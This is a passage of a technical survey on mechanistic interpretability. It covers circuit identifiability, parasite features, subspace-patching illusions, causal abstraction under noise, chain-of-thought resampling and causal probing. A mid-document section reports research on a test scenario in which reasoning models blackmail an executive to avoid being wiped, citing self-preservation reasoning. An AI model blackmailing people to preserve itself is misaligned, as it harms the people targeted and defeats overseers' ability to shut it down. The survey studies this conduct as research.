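Simple maps don't single out one explanation either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by trying every possibility in networks small enough to allow it. They were testing *identifiability*, which is whether the evidence rules out all but one explanation.

Their main example computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues searched it in two ways:

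- *Circuit first.* They ran every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network deleted. 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then counted the consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found 535.8 per circuit on average, or about 45,500 explanations in total.
- *Algorithm first.* They took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that gave an IIA of 100%. They found 159 such placements, with at least one for each algorithm.

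For example, suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we count activations above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes OR, and if we raise the threshold to 1.5, it computes AND. Both descriptions are correct, and the number of possible descriptions multiplies in a circuit with several such neurons.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

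These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons, and they count two circuits separately even if they differ by only one connection. Two different algorithms both reached an IIA of 100% in the same network, which is more telling than the totals.

All of these networks are tiny and compute Boolean functions of two inputs, so it is unclear how far the result extends to large models. Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in it, but they searched only its last few layers, which have at most three neurons each. That part is as small as the networks they had already studied, so the finding is little evidence that the result holds for larger ones.

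There are reasons to expect either outcome. A large model has far more components, and so more candidate explanations. But it also performs many tasks with the same components and can receive endlessly many inputs, each of which could rule out some candidates. XOR has only four inputs, so an explanation that fits all four can't be tested on any others. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to language models, but they think anyone who expects it to disappear should show why.

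Some of the ambiguity may not matter if the purpose is to predict or control the network, because two explanations that do this equally well are equally useful. It matters more if the purpose is to learn which algorithm the network runs. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring simpler explanations would settle that question, since it would mean rejecting an entirely different explanation for using one more neuron.

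Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid the choice by testing whether two models share an explanation without identifying it. They make variants of each model by altering components that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether they can tell the two groups' internal representations apart. They calibrated this on 600 small transformers built to detect permutations in six known ways. Models with the same mechanism scored high, while models that sort the numbers averaged 0.01 when compared with models that count them. This method could let researchers transfer an explanation from a small model to a large one, but they would still have to find the right explanation of the small one.

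### Parasite features

A linear map can't assign an output to each combination separately, so it can't work as a lookup table. *Parasite Features* (Sutter et al.) shows that it can still create a variable the network doesn't use.

Their thought experiment starts with a language model that matches verbs to subjects correctly, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". It adds one neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones but has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one on every input. It then takes a direction halfway between this idle neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number (singular or plural). Swapping the value along this halfway direction from "the woman" into "the man" changes the idle neuron, which has no effect, but it also shifts the number direction, which can turn "is" into "are". An experimenter would conclude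 that the model uses the subject's gender to choose the verb's number.

This is a *parasite feature*: an apparent variable made by joining a direction that separates inputs to an unrelated direction that steers outputs. To see when a linear map can produce one, write an interchange intervention on one coordinate as

$$h' = h_b + \langle r,\ h_s - h_b \rangle\, w$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and the source. The intervention measures how far the two differ along a *read* direction $r$ and adds that amount along a *write* direction $w$. An invertible linear map allows almost any pair of directions, provided that $\langle r, w \rangle = 1$. Let $d$ be the separating direction and $s$ the steering direction, both of length 1. If they are perpendicular, we can set $r = d$ and $w = d + \lambda s$. A difference along $d$ then moves the activations along $s$ by $\lambda$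 times as much.

The factor $\lambda$ has to be large enough to flip the output when the inputs belong to different classes, and small enough to leave it alone when they belong to the same class. The theorem states when such a $\lambda$ exists. Suppose that:

- one class of inputs lies above $\delta_d$ along $d$, and the other lies below $-\delta_d$;
- the model produces one behaviour whenever the activations lie above $\delta_s$ along $s$, and the other behaviour whenever they lie below $-\delta_s$;
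- $d$ and $s$ are not parallel, and

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}} > \frac{\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_s}{2\,\delta_d}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the smallest distance between ordinary activations and a steering threshold, $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the farthest that ordinary activations lie from zero along $s$, and $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ is the largest difference along $d$ within a class. If the classes are tight and well separated compared with the distance to the thresholds, some invertible linear map makes the model pass as an implementation of the algorithm "the class determines the behaviour".

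For example, suppose masculine and feminine subjects lie within 0.05 of −1 and +1, respectively, along the gender direction, so that $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}} = 0.1$ and we can take $\delta_d = 0.9$. All prompts lie at −3 along the number direction, and the verb is singular below −2 and plural above 2. Any $\lambda$ between 2.8 and 10 works. With $\lambda = 5$, a swap from a feminine source into a masculine base moves the activations by about 10 along the number direction, from −3 to about 7, and the verb becomes plural. A swap between two masculine subjects moves them by at most 0.5, so the verb stays singular.

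The theorem needs one more condition than the paper lists. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the model's ordinary answers must already agree with the algorithm. They agree for the carry but not for gender and verb number, where the algorithm would follow "the woman" with "are" and a competent model wouldn't. In that experiment, Sutter and colleagues required only that swaps between subjects of the same gender change nothing. The argument about swaps between genders is unaffected.

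With a rotation, the read and write directions have to be the same, so the map can't amplify anything. Sutter and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for rotations, but it requires $\delta_d > \varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_s$. In the example this condition would be 0.9 > 5, which is false, so the theorem wouldn't apply.

They then trained maps on real models, using a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. With these maps, gender controlled the verb's number across most layers of Pythia-1B, while rotations had a weaker effect. But in GPT-2 medium, rotations did just as well. In the best layer, a rotation raised the odds of the intended verb form about twelvefold.

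### The carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B

That parasite is harmless because nobody would propose that gender determines verb number. But the MIB benchmark offers the carry as a plausible variable. Rotations had failed to find it in Llama 3.1 8B, while the slightly more flexible map succeeded, most clearly in layer 20. Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to think that they had found a parasite, although the result would usually be taken to mean that a better tool had found the carry.

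One reason is where the activations lie on the plane that the map acts on. The researchers moved the activations to every point of this plane and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed by +10 or −10 along the other. Ordinary sums lay in a middle region where the answer didn't change. For comparison, the researchers fitted the same kind of map to a variable that Pythia-1B should actually use, whether the subject is singular or plural. For that variable, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

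Removing the plane from the activations lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes from the same layer left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The drop is slightly larger than chance would suggest, but tiny for a variable that nearly half of all two-digit sums depend on. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use the plane to carry, but not proof, because other components may have compensated for the loss.

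In the most persuasive check, the researchers trained the map on hypotheses that are certainly false. The original hypothesis was that changing the carry changes the answer by 10. They replaced 10 with each number from 1 to 9, so with 7, for example, the intervention should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 84. Every one of these interventions worked at least 96.6% of the time. Since nine false hypotheses passed the test, passing it can't be much evidence for the original one.

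None of this shows that Llama has no carry variable. It could encode one in a curved form that linear maps miss.

### The dispute over illusions in subspace patching

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had already described a similar case. It showed that patching a *subspace*, a few directions of an activation vector, can change a model's output as if it had changed a feature, even though the model works in another way. This illusion also joins two directions. One separates the inputs but has no effect on the output. The other is *dormant*, meaning that activations have the same value along it for all ordinary inputs, but changing that value would change the output. A patch along the diagonal between them uses the first direction to activate the second. Makelov and colleagues conclude that controlling a model's behaviour doesn't establish that one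 has located the feature behind it. They don't reject subspace patching, but they ask for more evidence that the subspace is the right one.

Wu and colleagues, who include several of the developers of DAS, replied in 2024. According to *Parasite Features*, they mainly argued that a genuine feature can also lie partly along directions that later layers don't read. For example, an early layer might write a feature diagonally across two directions, and the next layer might read only one of them. The feature would still be real even though half of it had no effect on the output. Méloux and colleagues report that the reply also defended explanations found by DAS as useful because they still let people predict and manipulate the model. Méloux and colleagues themselves think the dispute is resolved once each side says what its explanations are for.

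Wu and colleagues have a good answer to the objection of Makelov and colleagues if the aim is to control the model. If the aim is to learn how the model reaches its ordinary answers, usefulness for control doesn't help, and the objection stands. But Wu and colleagues are right that the presence of an ineffective component doesn't prove an illusion. A better sign is whether the effective component varies with the feature in ordinary runs, as it does in their example but can't when the direction is dormant.

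Parasite features make the objection harder to answer because neither direction has to be idle or dormant. The separating direction may encode something the model uses for another task, and the steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs. Sutter and colleagues regard the earlier illusions as a special case. They consider the combination of the two directions unfaithful because the model doesn't connect them itself.

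### Which safeguards survive

Restricting the map to linear functions rules out the lookup table but not parasites. Sutter and colleagues suggested this restriction in 2025 for researchers who have reason to believe that a variable is linear. Restricting the map further, to rotations, makes parasites harder to produce, but the proof for rotations and the result in GPT-2 medium show that they can still occur. Restricting the map also doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, since Méloux and colleagues found their many explanations using only groups of neurons and ranges of activation.

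Restricting the map also has a drawback, because a map that is too simple may miss some variables. There is evidence, for example, that language models arrange the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. The title of the 2025 paper refers to this dilemma, in which a test can reject a right explanation if the map is strict and accept a wrong one if the map is flexible. Researchers had the same argument about *probes*, small models trained to read a variable from activations, and never settled how complex a probe should be.

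Testing necessity as well as sufficiency helps guard against parasites, as the carry example shows, but either result is hard to interpret. When a necessary component is removed, backup components can compensate and hide the loss. If the steering direction has a real function elsewhere in the model, removing it will cause damage and make a parasite look necessary. With an unrestricted map, the test offers no protection, because whoever builds the lookup table can also store the right outputs for the ablations.

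Inspecting the geometry worked well in the plane that Sutter and colleagues examined, but no theorem shows that it works in general. The two directions of a parasite needn't be perpendicular, and a map that uses hundreds of coordinates has no simple picture to inspect.

Requiring an explanation to hold on new inputs is the best defence against the lookup table. The theorem's guarantee covers only the listed inputs that the map was built for, and the map for the untrained Pythia model failed on new names. New inputs can also expose an explanation that credits the wrong cause. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which affects the output. An explanation that names the other input passes every test until someone makes the two differ.

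But parasites can generalise. In another experiment in *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues trained a map on Llama so that a sentence's topic, food or entertainment, controlled whether the model called its sentiment positive or negative. With nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, a swap still made the intended label about 37 times more probable relative to the other. The map generalised because the topic and sentiment directions are both real properties of the model, even though the connection between them is false.

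Another safeguard, which the proofs do not undermine, is to fit the same kind of map to hypotheses known to be false, as Sutter and colleagues did with the numbers from 1 to 9. This directly measures how often wrong explanations pass. It needs no theory of how networks encode information, and it works for both linear and non-linear maps. However, the result depends on which false hypotheses are chosen. If they are harder to fit than the wrong explanation a researcher actually believes, they will fail, and the test will look more reliable than it is.

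## Explanations and models that involve chance

Most of the tests so far assume that every intervention has one right outcome. For example, when a researcher puts the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, the network should output 81, and any other answer counts against the explanation.

This assumption, determinism, enters in three places. First, a *forward pass*, in which the network processes a text once and computes probabilities for the next token, always gives the same probabilities for the same text and patched activations, apart from rounding. Second, the high-level model gives exactly one answer for each intervention. Third, an exact explanation has to be right every time. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) starts from a definition that requires the two models to agree in every context and under every allowed intervention, so a single mismatch refutes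 the explanation.

Chance can enter through a high-level model that predicts only probabilities, or through the software that samples the language model's text. In a long answer, each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next, so one unlikely early word can change the rest of the answer.

### Matching the noise

A causal model can include chance through *exogenous noise* variables, which get their values from outside the model according to a probability distribution. Fixing these values determines the values of all the other variables in the model.

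If both the system and its explanation contain noise, we can compare them in two ways. A case-by-case comparison needs a *coupling*, a rule $\tau_u$ that translates each noise value $u$ in the system into a noise value in the explanation. The two results must then agree for every $u$:

$$\mathcal{H}_{\nu}\big(\tau_u(u)\big) = \tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{\mu}(u)\big)$$

As before, $\mu$ is an intervention on the system and $\nu$ is the matching intervention on the high-level model. This comparison is *counterfactual* because it concerns what would have happened in the same case, with the same random draws, under a different intervention.

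The other comparison is *interventional*. It requires only that the explanation and the model produce each result equally often, not that they match in each individual case. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) defines consistency this way, as equality of the two distributions under every intervention in a chosen set.

To see the difference, let $U$ be the result of a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and let $X$ be a variable that we can set to 0 or 1. One mechanism is $Y = U$, which ignores $X$. The other is $Y = X \text{ XOR } U$, which reverses the result when $X = 1$.

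| Coin | $Y = U$, with $X = 0$ | $Y = U$, with $X = 1$ | $Y = X$ XOR $U$, with $X = 0$ | $Y = X$ XOR $U$, with $X = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In every column, $Y$ is 1 half the time, so we can't tell the two mechanisms apart by only setting $X$ and counting results, however many trials we run. But for a given coin toss, flipping $X$ never changes $Y$ in one mechanism and always changes it in the other. If we could replay the same toss with a different $X$, one pair of runs would show which mechanism we have.

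Suppose the system computes $Y = X \text{ XOR } U$, where $U$ is a fair coin flip, and someone explains it as $Y = U$. This wrong explanation gets a perfect score on an interventional comparison, but a case-by-case comparison reveals the error. If the coupling matches heads in the system with heads in the explanation, the two disagree whenever $X = 1$, and if it matches heads with tails, they disagree whenever $X = 0$. Without a coupling, the two coins would be independent, and even the right explanation would disagree with the system half the time.

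A case-by-case match guarantees a match of distributions. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) distinguishes notions of abstraction for deterministic models from one for probabilistic models. Beckers and colleagues note that if the deterministic kind holds, then for any probabilities we assign to the system's noise, there are probabilities for the explanation's noise that make the distributions agree. The coin example shows that distributions can also match when individual cases do not.

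The study of ten systems by Méloux and colleagues leaves this problem open. Their causal abstraction error (CAE) allows for a coupling, but all their high-level models are deterministic, so there was no high-level noise to match. Some simulations, such as the gas, are random, but the researchers drew this randomness afresh in each run and specified no coupling for it. They leave counterfactual comparisons with a real coupling to future work. In several systems, noise appears only as a defect, as when they broke the explanation of the logic circuit by adding random noise to the wires. Their results therefore show that CAE can detect when noise has made a deterministic explanation wrong, but not that it can distinguish a right noisy explanation from a wrong one.

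### When there is no coin to replay

Asking what would have happened with the same random draw assumes that some variable holds the result of that draw. Judea Pearl, whose framework most of this research uses, assumes that we can turn any probabilistic model into a deterministic one by adding unobserved variables. The statistician Philip Dawid objects that these variables often correspond to nothing real, and that counterfactual questions are then meaningless.

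Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, agrees with Dawid that the extra variables can be unrealistic and shows that this happens even in simple settings. But he argues that counterfactuals still have probabilities. If a model leaves out nothing that influences the outcome, then what happens under one setting of $X$ carries no information about what would have happened under another. On this view, if $X$ was 0 and $Y$ was 1, then $Y$ would have had a 50% chance of being 1 if $X$ had been 1. The same data therefore fit three accounts, in which flipping $X$ changes $Y$ never, always, or half the time.

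Beckers counts computer programs, including AI systems, among the cases where we can know that a causal model is complete, because people built them. For a language model, though, this depends on whether "the system" includes the software that draws the tokens. Suppose the language model gives answers A and B a probability of 50% each, and after an intervention gives B and C 50% each. On one run without the intervention, the software drew B. These probabilities alone don't determine whether it would still have drawn B with the intervention.

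- One common method draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gives each answer a stretch of that range, in alphabetical order. B has the upper half before the intervention and the lower half after it, so with the same random number, B always becomes C.
- Another method (the Gumbel-max trick) adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each answer's probability and picks the highest total. With the same random numbers, B stays B two-thirds of the time.

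The network's probabilities are the same in both cases, so the network alone doesn't determine how a particular draw would have turned out. An explanation of the network can be right or wrong about how often each answer occurs, but it has to cover the sampling software too before it can be right or wrong about a single draw. Researchers can still compare activations inside a forward pass case by case, because those involve no draws.

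*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) handles this sensibly by defining consistency separately for each question. A high-level model then counts as an abstraction only for the quantities on which it agrees with the system. $Y = U$ is a valid abstraction of $X \text{ XOR } U$ for the question "How often is $Y$ equal to 1 if we set $X$ to 1?" but not for "Would $Y$ have been different?"

### Worst-case and average error

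Even without noise, few explanations match a system exactly. Beckers and colleagues give the example of the ideal gas law, which is inaccurate for real gases but extremely useful. Measuring how closely an approximate explanation matches a system requires combining the mismatches under many interventions into one number.

*Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) compares distributions for each intervention and takes the largest distance as the overall error. The experiments with CAE use the average instead. If an explanation is completely wrong on one intervention in 100 and perfect on the rest, its worst-case error is 1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and its average error is 0.01. The worst case is the better measure for someone worried about a rare trigger for dangerous behaviour, and it doesn't depend on how often the researcher samples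 each intervention. But it is hard to estimate, because researchers may not have tried the worst intervention.

Sampling noise can make a correct explanation look wrong. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts a 50% rate under each of 100 interventions, and we check it by drawing 100 outputs per intervention. The observed rates will differ from 50% by about 4 percentage points on average, and the largest difference will be about 14 points. A worst-case score therefore needs many more draws per intervention, or a correction for the number of interventions.

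Errors also accumulate when one explanation rests on another, as when a circuit explains a network and an algorithm explains the circuit. Méloux and colleagues prove that the average error of the combined explanation is at most the sum of the average errors of the two steps, so errors of 0.05 and 0.08 give at most 0.13. The proof measures error by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It also requires the interventions sampled at each level to correspond.

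### How many draws a claim about rates needs

If an explanation predicts that the answer is always 81, one draw can refute it. A claim about rates needs many more. Suppose that the explanation predicts an answer 50% of the time, but the true rate is 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, we need about

$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}\right)^2}{(0.6 - 0.5)^2} \approx 194$$

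draws. If the true rate were 51%, we would need nearly 20,000. And if we have to estimate both rates, for example with and without a certain sentence in the model's reasoning, 60% against 50% takes about 390 draws on each side.

When the answer is a single token, this extra computation is unnecessary, because one forward pass gives the exact probability of every token. It is needed when the model writes at length, since there are far too many possible texts to add up their probabilities.

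### Resampling a chain of thought

*Reasoning models* are language models that write a long *chain of thought* before they answer. Most attempts to interpret this reasoning study a single chain. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that one chain is not enough, because the model could have written many others for the same prompt. A sentence may come just before the decision in one chain even though the model would usually have decided the same way without it.

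Nobody can list all possible chains, but anyone who can run the model can cut a chain at some point and have the model write the rest again. To measure the importance of a sentence, Macar and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They keep everything before the sentence and have the model continue 100 times from there.
2. They keep the continuations that replace the sentence with one of a different meaning, as judged by a model that measures how similar sentences are.
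3. They compare how often each outcome occurs in these continuations with how often it occurs when the original sentence stays in place. The measure is again the KL divergence, where 0 means no difference.

However, a model often repeats a deleted thought a few sentences later, so its deletion seems to have no effect. They therefore also measure a sentence's *resilience*, the number of rounds of resampling its content survives. After each new continuation, they look for the sentence most similar to the deleted one. If it is similar enough, they cut the text there and resample. A stricter measure of importance uses only continuations in which the content never returns.

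### Does a wish to survive lead to blackmail?

Macar and colleagues applied these methods to a well-known test scenario. An AI system that handles a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the system at 5 pm. Some models respond by blackmailing the executive, and their reasoning often contains sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." Readers naturally take such a sentence to be the motive.

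For each of four open-weight reasoning models, the researchers took 20 chains that ended in blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation were the least resilient in every model and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their permanent removal hardly changed the outcomes. The KL divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003, which corresponds to a shift of at most about 4 percentage points in the probability of blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing to email the executive a threat, had much larger effects.

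The result for plans comes partly from how the strict measure is defined. To find the effect of a plan to blackmail, it uses only continuations in which no similar plan ever appears. A model that never mentions such a plan is unlikely to blackmail anyone, so the measure would show a large effect even if the original sentence had done little. Under the simpler measure, which doesn't select on later text, all kinds of sentences had roughly equal importance.

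The result for self-preservation is more convincing, because selection of this kind would usually exaggerate an effect, and the measured effect was close to zero. But it covers only the effect of the sentences. The motive could still matter, because the emails about the shutdown stay in the prompt when the sentences are removed, and the model could respond to the threat without writing about it. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't present it as definitive evidence about whether current models try to preserve themselves. They studied self-preservation only in this scenario.

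### Handwritten edits and the model's own sentences

Earlier studies often edited a chain of thought by hand. Macar and colleagues compared such edits with sentences that the model produced at the same point. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models or other chains changed the rate of blackmail very little. Sentences that the model generated at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

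They conclude that artificial edits can understate the causal role of the text, because the model ignores or corrects sentences that don't fit. This is plausible, but how specific the sentences are may also contribute. A model's next token depends only on the text so far, not on who wrote it, so the larger effect must come from the wording, and sentences written in context tend to be more specific. For example, "However, that's speculative" is an objection to a particular plan, while "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could follow anything.

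The advantage also varies by task. In the blackmail scenario, 11% of the model's own sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 25% of the handwritten ones. On mathematics problems, 32% of the model's own sentences had no visible effect, compared with 9% of the handwritten ones.

### Moving text between prompts

Resampling can also trace the influence of something the model never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They chose 40 questions on which the hint made the model give the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often, and for each one they picked a chain of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. Then they copied the first sentence of the chain into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations, did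 the same with the first two sentences, and so on.

This method applies activation patching to text. As they copied more sentences, the hinted answer usually became more common gradually, rather than jumping at one sentence. The hint seems to have biased many small choices in the reasoning. For example, the word "Wait", which often precedes a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint. Someone who looks for a single false statement in such a chain may not find one.

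In another experiment, they had a model judge eight résumés under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. They generated 500 chains for each version and resampled only once from each sentence, then grouped similar sentences and averaged the effects within each group. This method estimates the usual effect of a kind of sentence, but it is less precise about any single sentence.

### Models that repair their reasoning

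Several 2026 studies found that many edits to a chain of thought make little difference to the answer. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted the reasoning of nine models at five points. They used seven kinds of edits, including false facts, random characters and passages from Wikipedia, and sampled eight continuations each time. In most cases, a majority of the continuations still reached the right answer.

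The text still matters. The models often responded to the intrusion with expressions of doubt and returned to the problem, sometimes at great length. Paraphrasing the reasoning so far, which should be harmless, lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. The paraphrases removed most expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style.

Moderate drops in accuracy also have little effect on the scores. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had solved, and counted a model as robust if at least five of eight continuations were right. A model whose accuracy fell from 100% to 80% would still pass this test about 94% of the time.

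*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) attributes similar results to redundancy: removing or altering one step rarely matters because the model can recover the answer from the others. Backup components inside a network pose the same problem. The paper addresses it by removing many steps at once. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaces the whole chain with an ellipsis, or adds a mistake that implies the opposite answer. It uses 50 correct answers for each model and dataset, so a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

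In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) avoid much of the sampling noise by reading the model's answer probabilities at the end of each reasoning step. They find that the model usually settles on an answer abruptly, often in a single step, and that later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. Stopping once the model had settled shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. But these probabilities measure how likely the model is to give an answer if it stops at that step, which can differ from how likely it is to give that answer after more reasoning. Resampling measures the latter but takes much more compute.

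### From the text to the mechanism

Resampling tests how text affects the text that follows, not how the network processes it. Two networks that assigned the same probabilities to every continuation of every text would give the same results in all of these experiments, even if their internal mechanisms were different. The high-level model being tested has sentences as its variables, and each forward pass remains a black box.

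Some researchers therefore intervene on the computation behind the reasoning. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) changes selected model parameters instead of the words of a step, and measures how much the model's confidence in the answer changes. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies models that reason in vectors instead of words. It treats each vector as a variable in a causal model, replaces one at a time, and traces the effect on later steps and on the answer.

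Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, had two language models solve school arithmetic problems step by step and saved the activation vectors at each token. They then patched one saved vector at a time into a run in which the prompt asked for only the answer. Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems when it answered directly without a patch, and 84.6% when it wrote out its reasoning. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led to the right answer.

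The 99.5% is less impressive than it looks because the search was so large. A chain of 100 tokens allows about 1,600 patches in this model. If each had an independent 0.3% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. When the researchers replaced the vectors behind successful patches with random ones of the same length, only 20.7% still led to the right answer, which shows that the content of most successful patches mattered. But real patches succeeded only 18% to 33% of the time, depending on the layer. Random vectors might do worse at the positions where real patches failed, so a fair comparison would try them everywhere.

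Mehrafarin and colleagues also removed chance from the output by always taking the most probable token. Each patch then needs only one run, which made a search of this size feasible, but the result no longer shows how much a patch changed the probabilities. If the answer depends on one token with one main rival, a patch that raises the right answer from 49% to 51% counts as a complete success, and one that raises it from 5% to 45% counts as a failure.

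## Variables with more than two values, and explanations that hold only on some inputs

Many variables in these tests have only two values. The carry in a sum is 0 or 1, a subject is singular or plural, and the theorem about parasite features assumes two classes of inputs. Such variables are easy to test. A researcher who wants to change one has only one other value to choose. A single direction often separates the two groups of activations, so moving an activation along it switches the value. If the output changes, it usually changes to the predicted answer, because there are only two candidates.

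A variable with $k$ values allows $k(k-1)$ changes from one value to another, which is 2 for a yes-or-no variable and 90 for a digit. A random guess at the new value is right 50% of the time for a yes-or-no variable and 10% of the time for a digit, so a score of 60% is close to guessing for a yes-or-no variable but far above it for a digit.

A variable that holds a digit also takes more trials to test than a yes-or-no variable. Suppose an explanation is wrong about only one of the 90 possible changes from one digit to another, and each trial tests one change at random. By the earlier formula, $3/p$, it takes about 270 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing the error. If an explanation is wrong about one of the two possible changes to a yes-or-no variable, five trials are enough.

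### Scores for causal probing

In *causal probing*, a researcher trains a probe to read a property from a model's activations, uses the probe to edit that property, and runs the rest of the model on the edited activations. Unlike an interchange intervention, this doesn't require a second input to copy activations from. But the researcher has to check that the edit changed the intended property and nothing else.

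Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed three scores for this. They use *validation probes*, which they train separately from the probes that guide the edits. *Completeness* measures how close the validation probe's reading is to the intended one:

$$C = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^*)$$

Here $\hat{P}$ is the probe's distribution over values after the edit, $P^*$ is the intended distribution, and $\delta$ is total variation. If the aim is to set one value, $C$ is the probability the probe assigns to that value. *Selectivity*, $S$, measures how little the probe's reading of other properties changes, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of $C$ and $S$, $2CS/(C+S)$, so an edit that does nothing can't score well just by being perfectly selective.

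The number of values affects what these scores mean. An edit that erased the property and left the probe undecided would have a completeness of 0.5 for a yes-or-no property but 0.1 for a digit. For properties with more than two values, Canby and colleagues average completeness over all possible new values, so an edit that worked perfectly for eight of the nine other digits and failed completely for the remaining one would still score 0.89.

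However, both properties in their experiment had only two values. BERT had to choose the verb in sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The properties were whether the subject ("boy") was singular or plural, and whether the noun just before the gap ("keys") was singular or plural. They stayed with BERT because it is well studied and many of these methods were designed for similar models. They also point out that researchers have no agreed way to interpret even BERT.

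*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scores to Llama 3 8B, using sentences from the same collection. It also introduced HDMI, a method that needs no probe to guide the edit. The table gives completeness, selectivity and reliability, in that order, for edits to the final layer.

| Method | How it edits the activations | BERT | Llama 3 8B |
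|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | raises the model's score for one verb form and lowers it for the other | not run | 0.94, 0.81, 0.87 |
| AlterRep | pushes them across the planes that separate the two values | 1.00, 0.72, 0.83 | 0.95, 0.65, 0.77 |
| PGD | moves them in small steps until a probe reads the new value | 0.73, 0.39, 0.51 | 0.54, 0.41, 0.47 |
| FGSM | does the same in a single step | 0.89, 0.40, 0.55 | 0.58, 0.33, 0.42 |
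| INLP | removes the directions that predict the property | 0.33, 0.78, 0.46 | not run |

AlterRep beat PGD and FGSM on both models, which is some evidence that results on BERT carry over to a much larger model. But on Pythia-70M, which Khorasani and colleagues also tested, AlterRep did worse than FGSM (0.49 compared with 0.61). The final layer may also be a special case, because PGD and FGSM were more reliable than AlterRep in BERT's first nine layers.

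HDMI's high score is weak evidence of how Llama chooses a verb. In the final layer, HDMI adds the difference between the model's output vectors for the two verb forms, which changes the answer almost directly, regardless of how the model reached it. Khorasani and colleagues also judged the edits by validation probes rather than by the model's output.

Some of their other scores look too easy to reach. On a task about gender, with prompts such as "John walked because", all four methods had a selectivity of exactly 1. The edit was supposed to leave one property alone, the most recent preposition, but this prompt has none, so there was probably nothing to disturb.

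The property to be changed still had only two values in the larger model, though the property to be left alone had three or five. AlterRep can't handle more than two values without changes, because it separates them with a plane, which has only two sides.

Even the check on the model's behaviour relies on the variable having only two values. AlterRep lowered BERT's accuracy on the verbs from 98.6% to almost zero. Since there were only two verb forms, BERT must have nearly always chosen the form the edit was meant to produce. If there had been ten possible answers, an accuracy of zero would not show whether BERT had chosen the intended one.

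### The sum behind the month

Months, weekdays and hours have 12, 7 and 24 values. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, which later layers turn into February. The model does not move six steps around a circle, as one might guess from earlier studies showing that language models arrange the months that way in calendar order.

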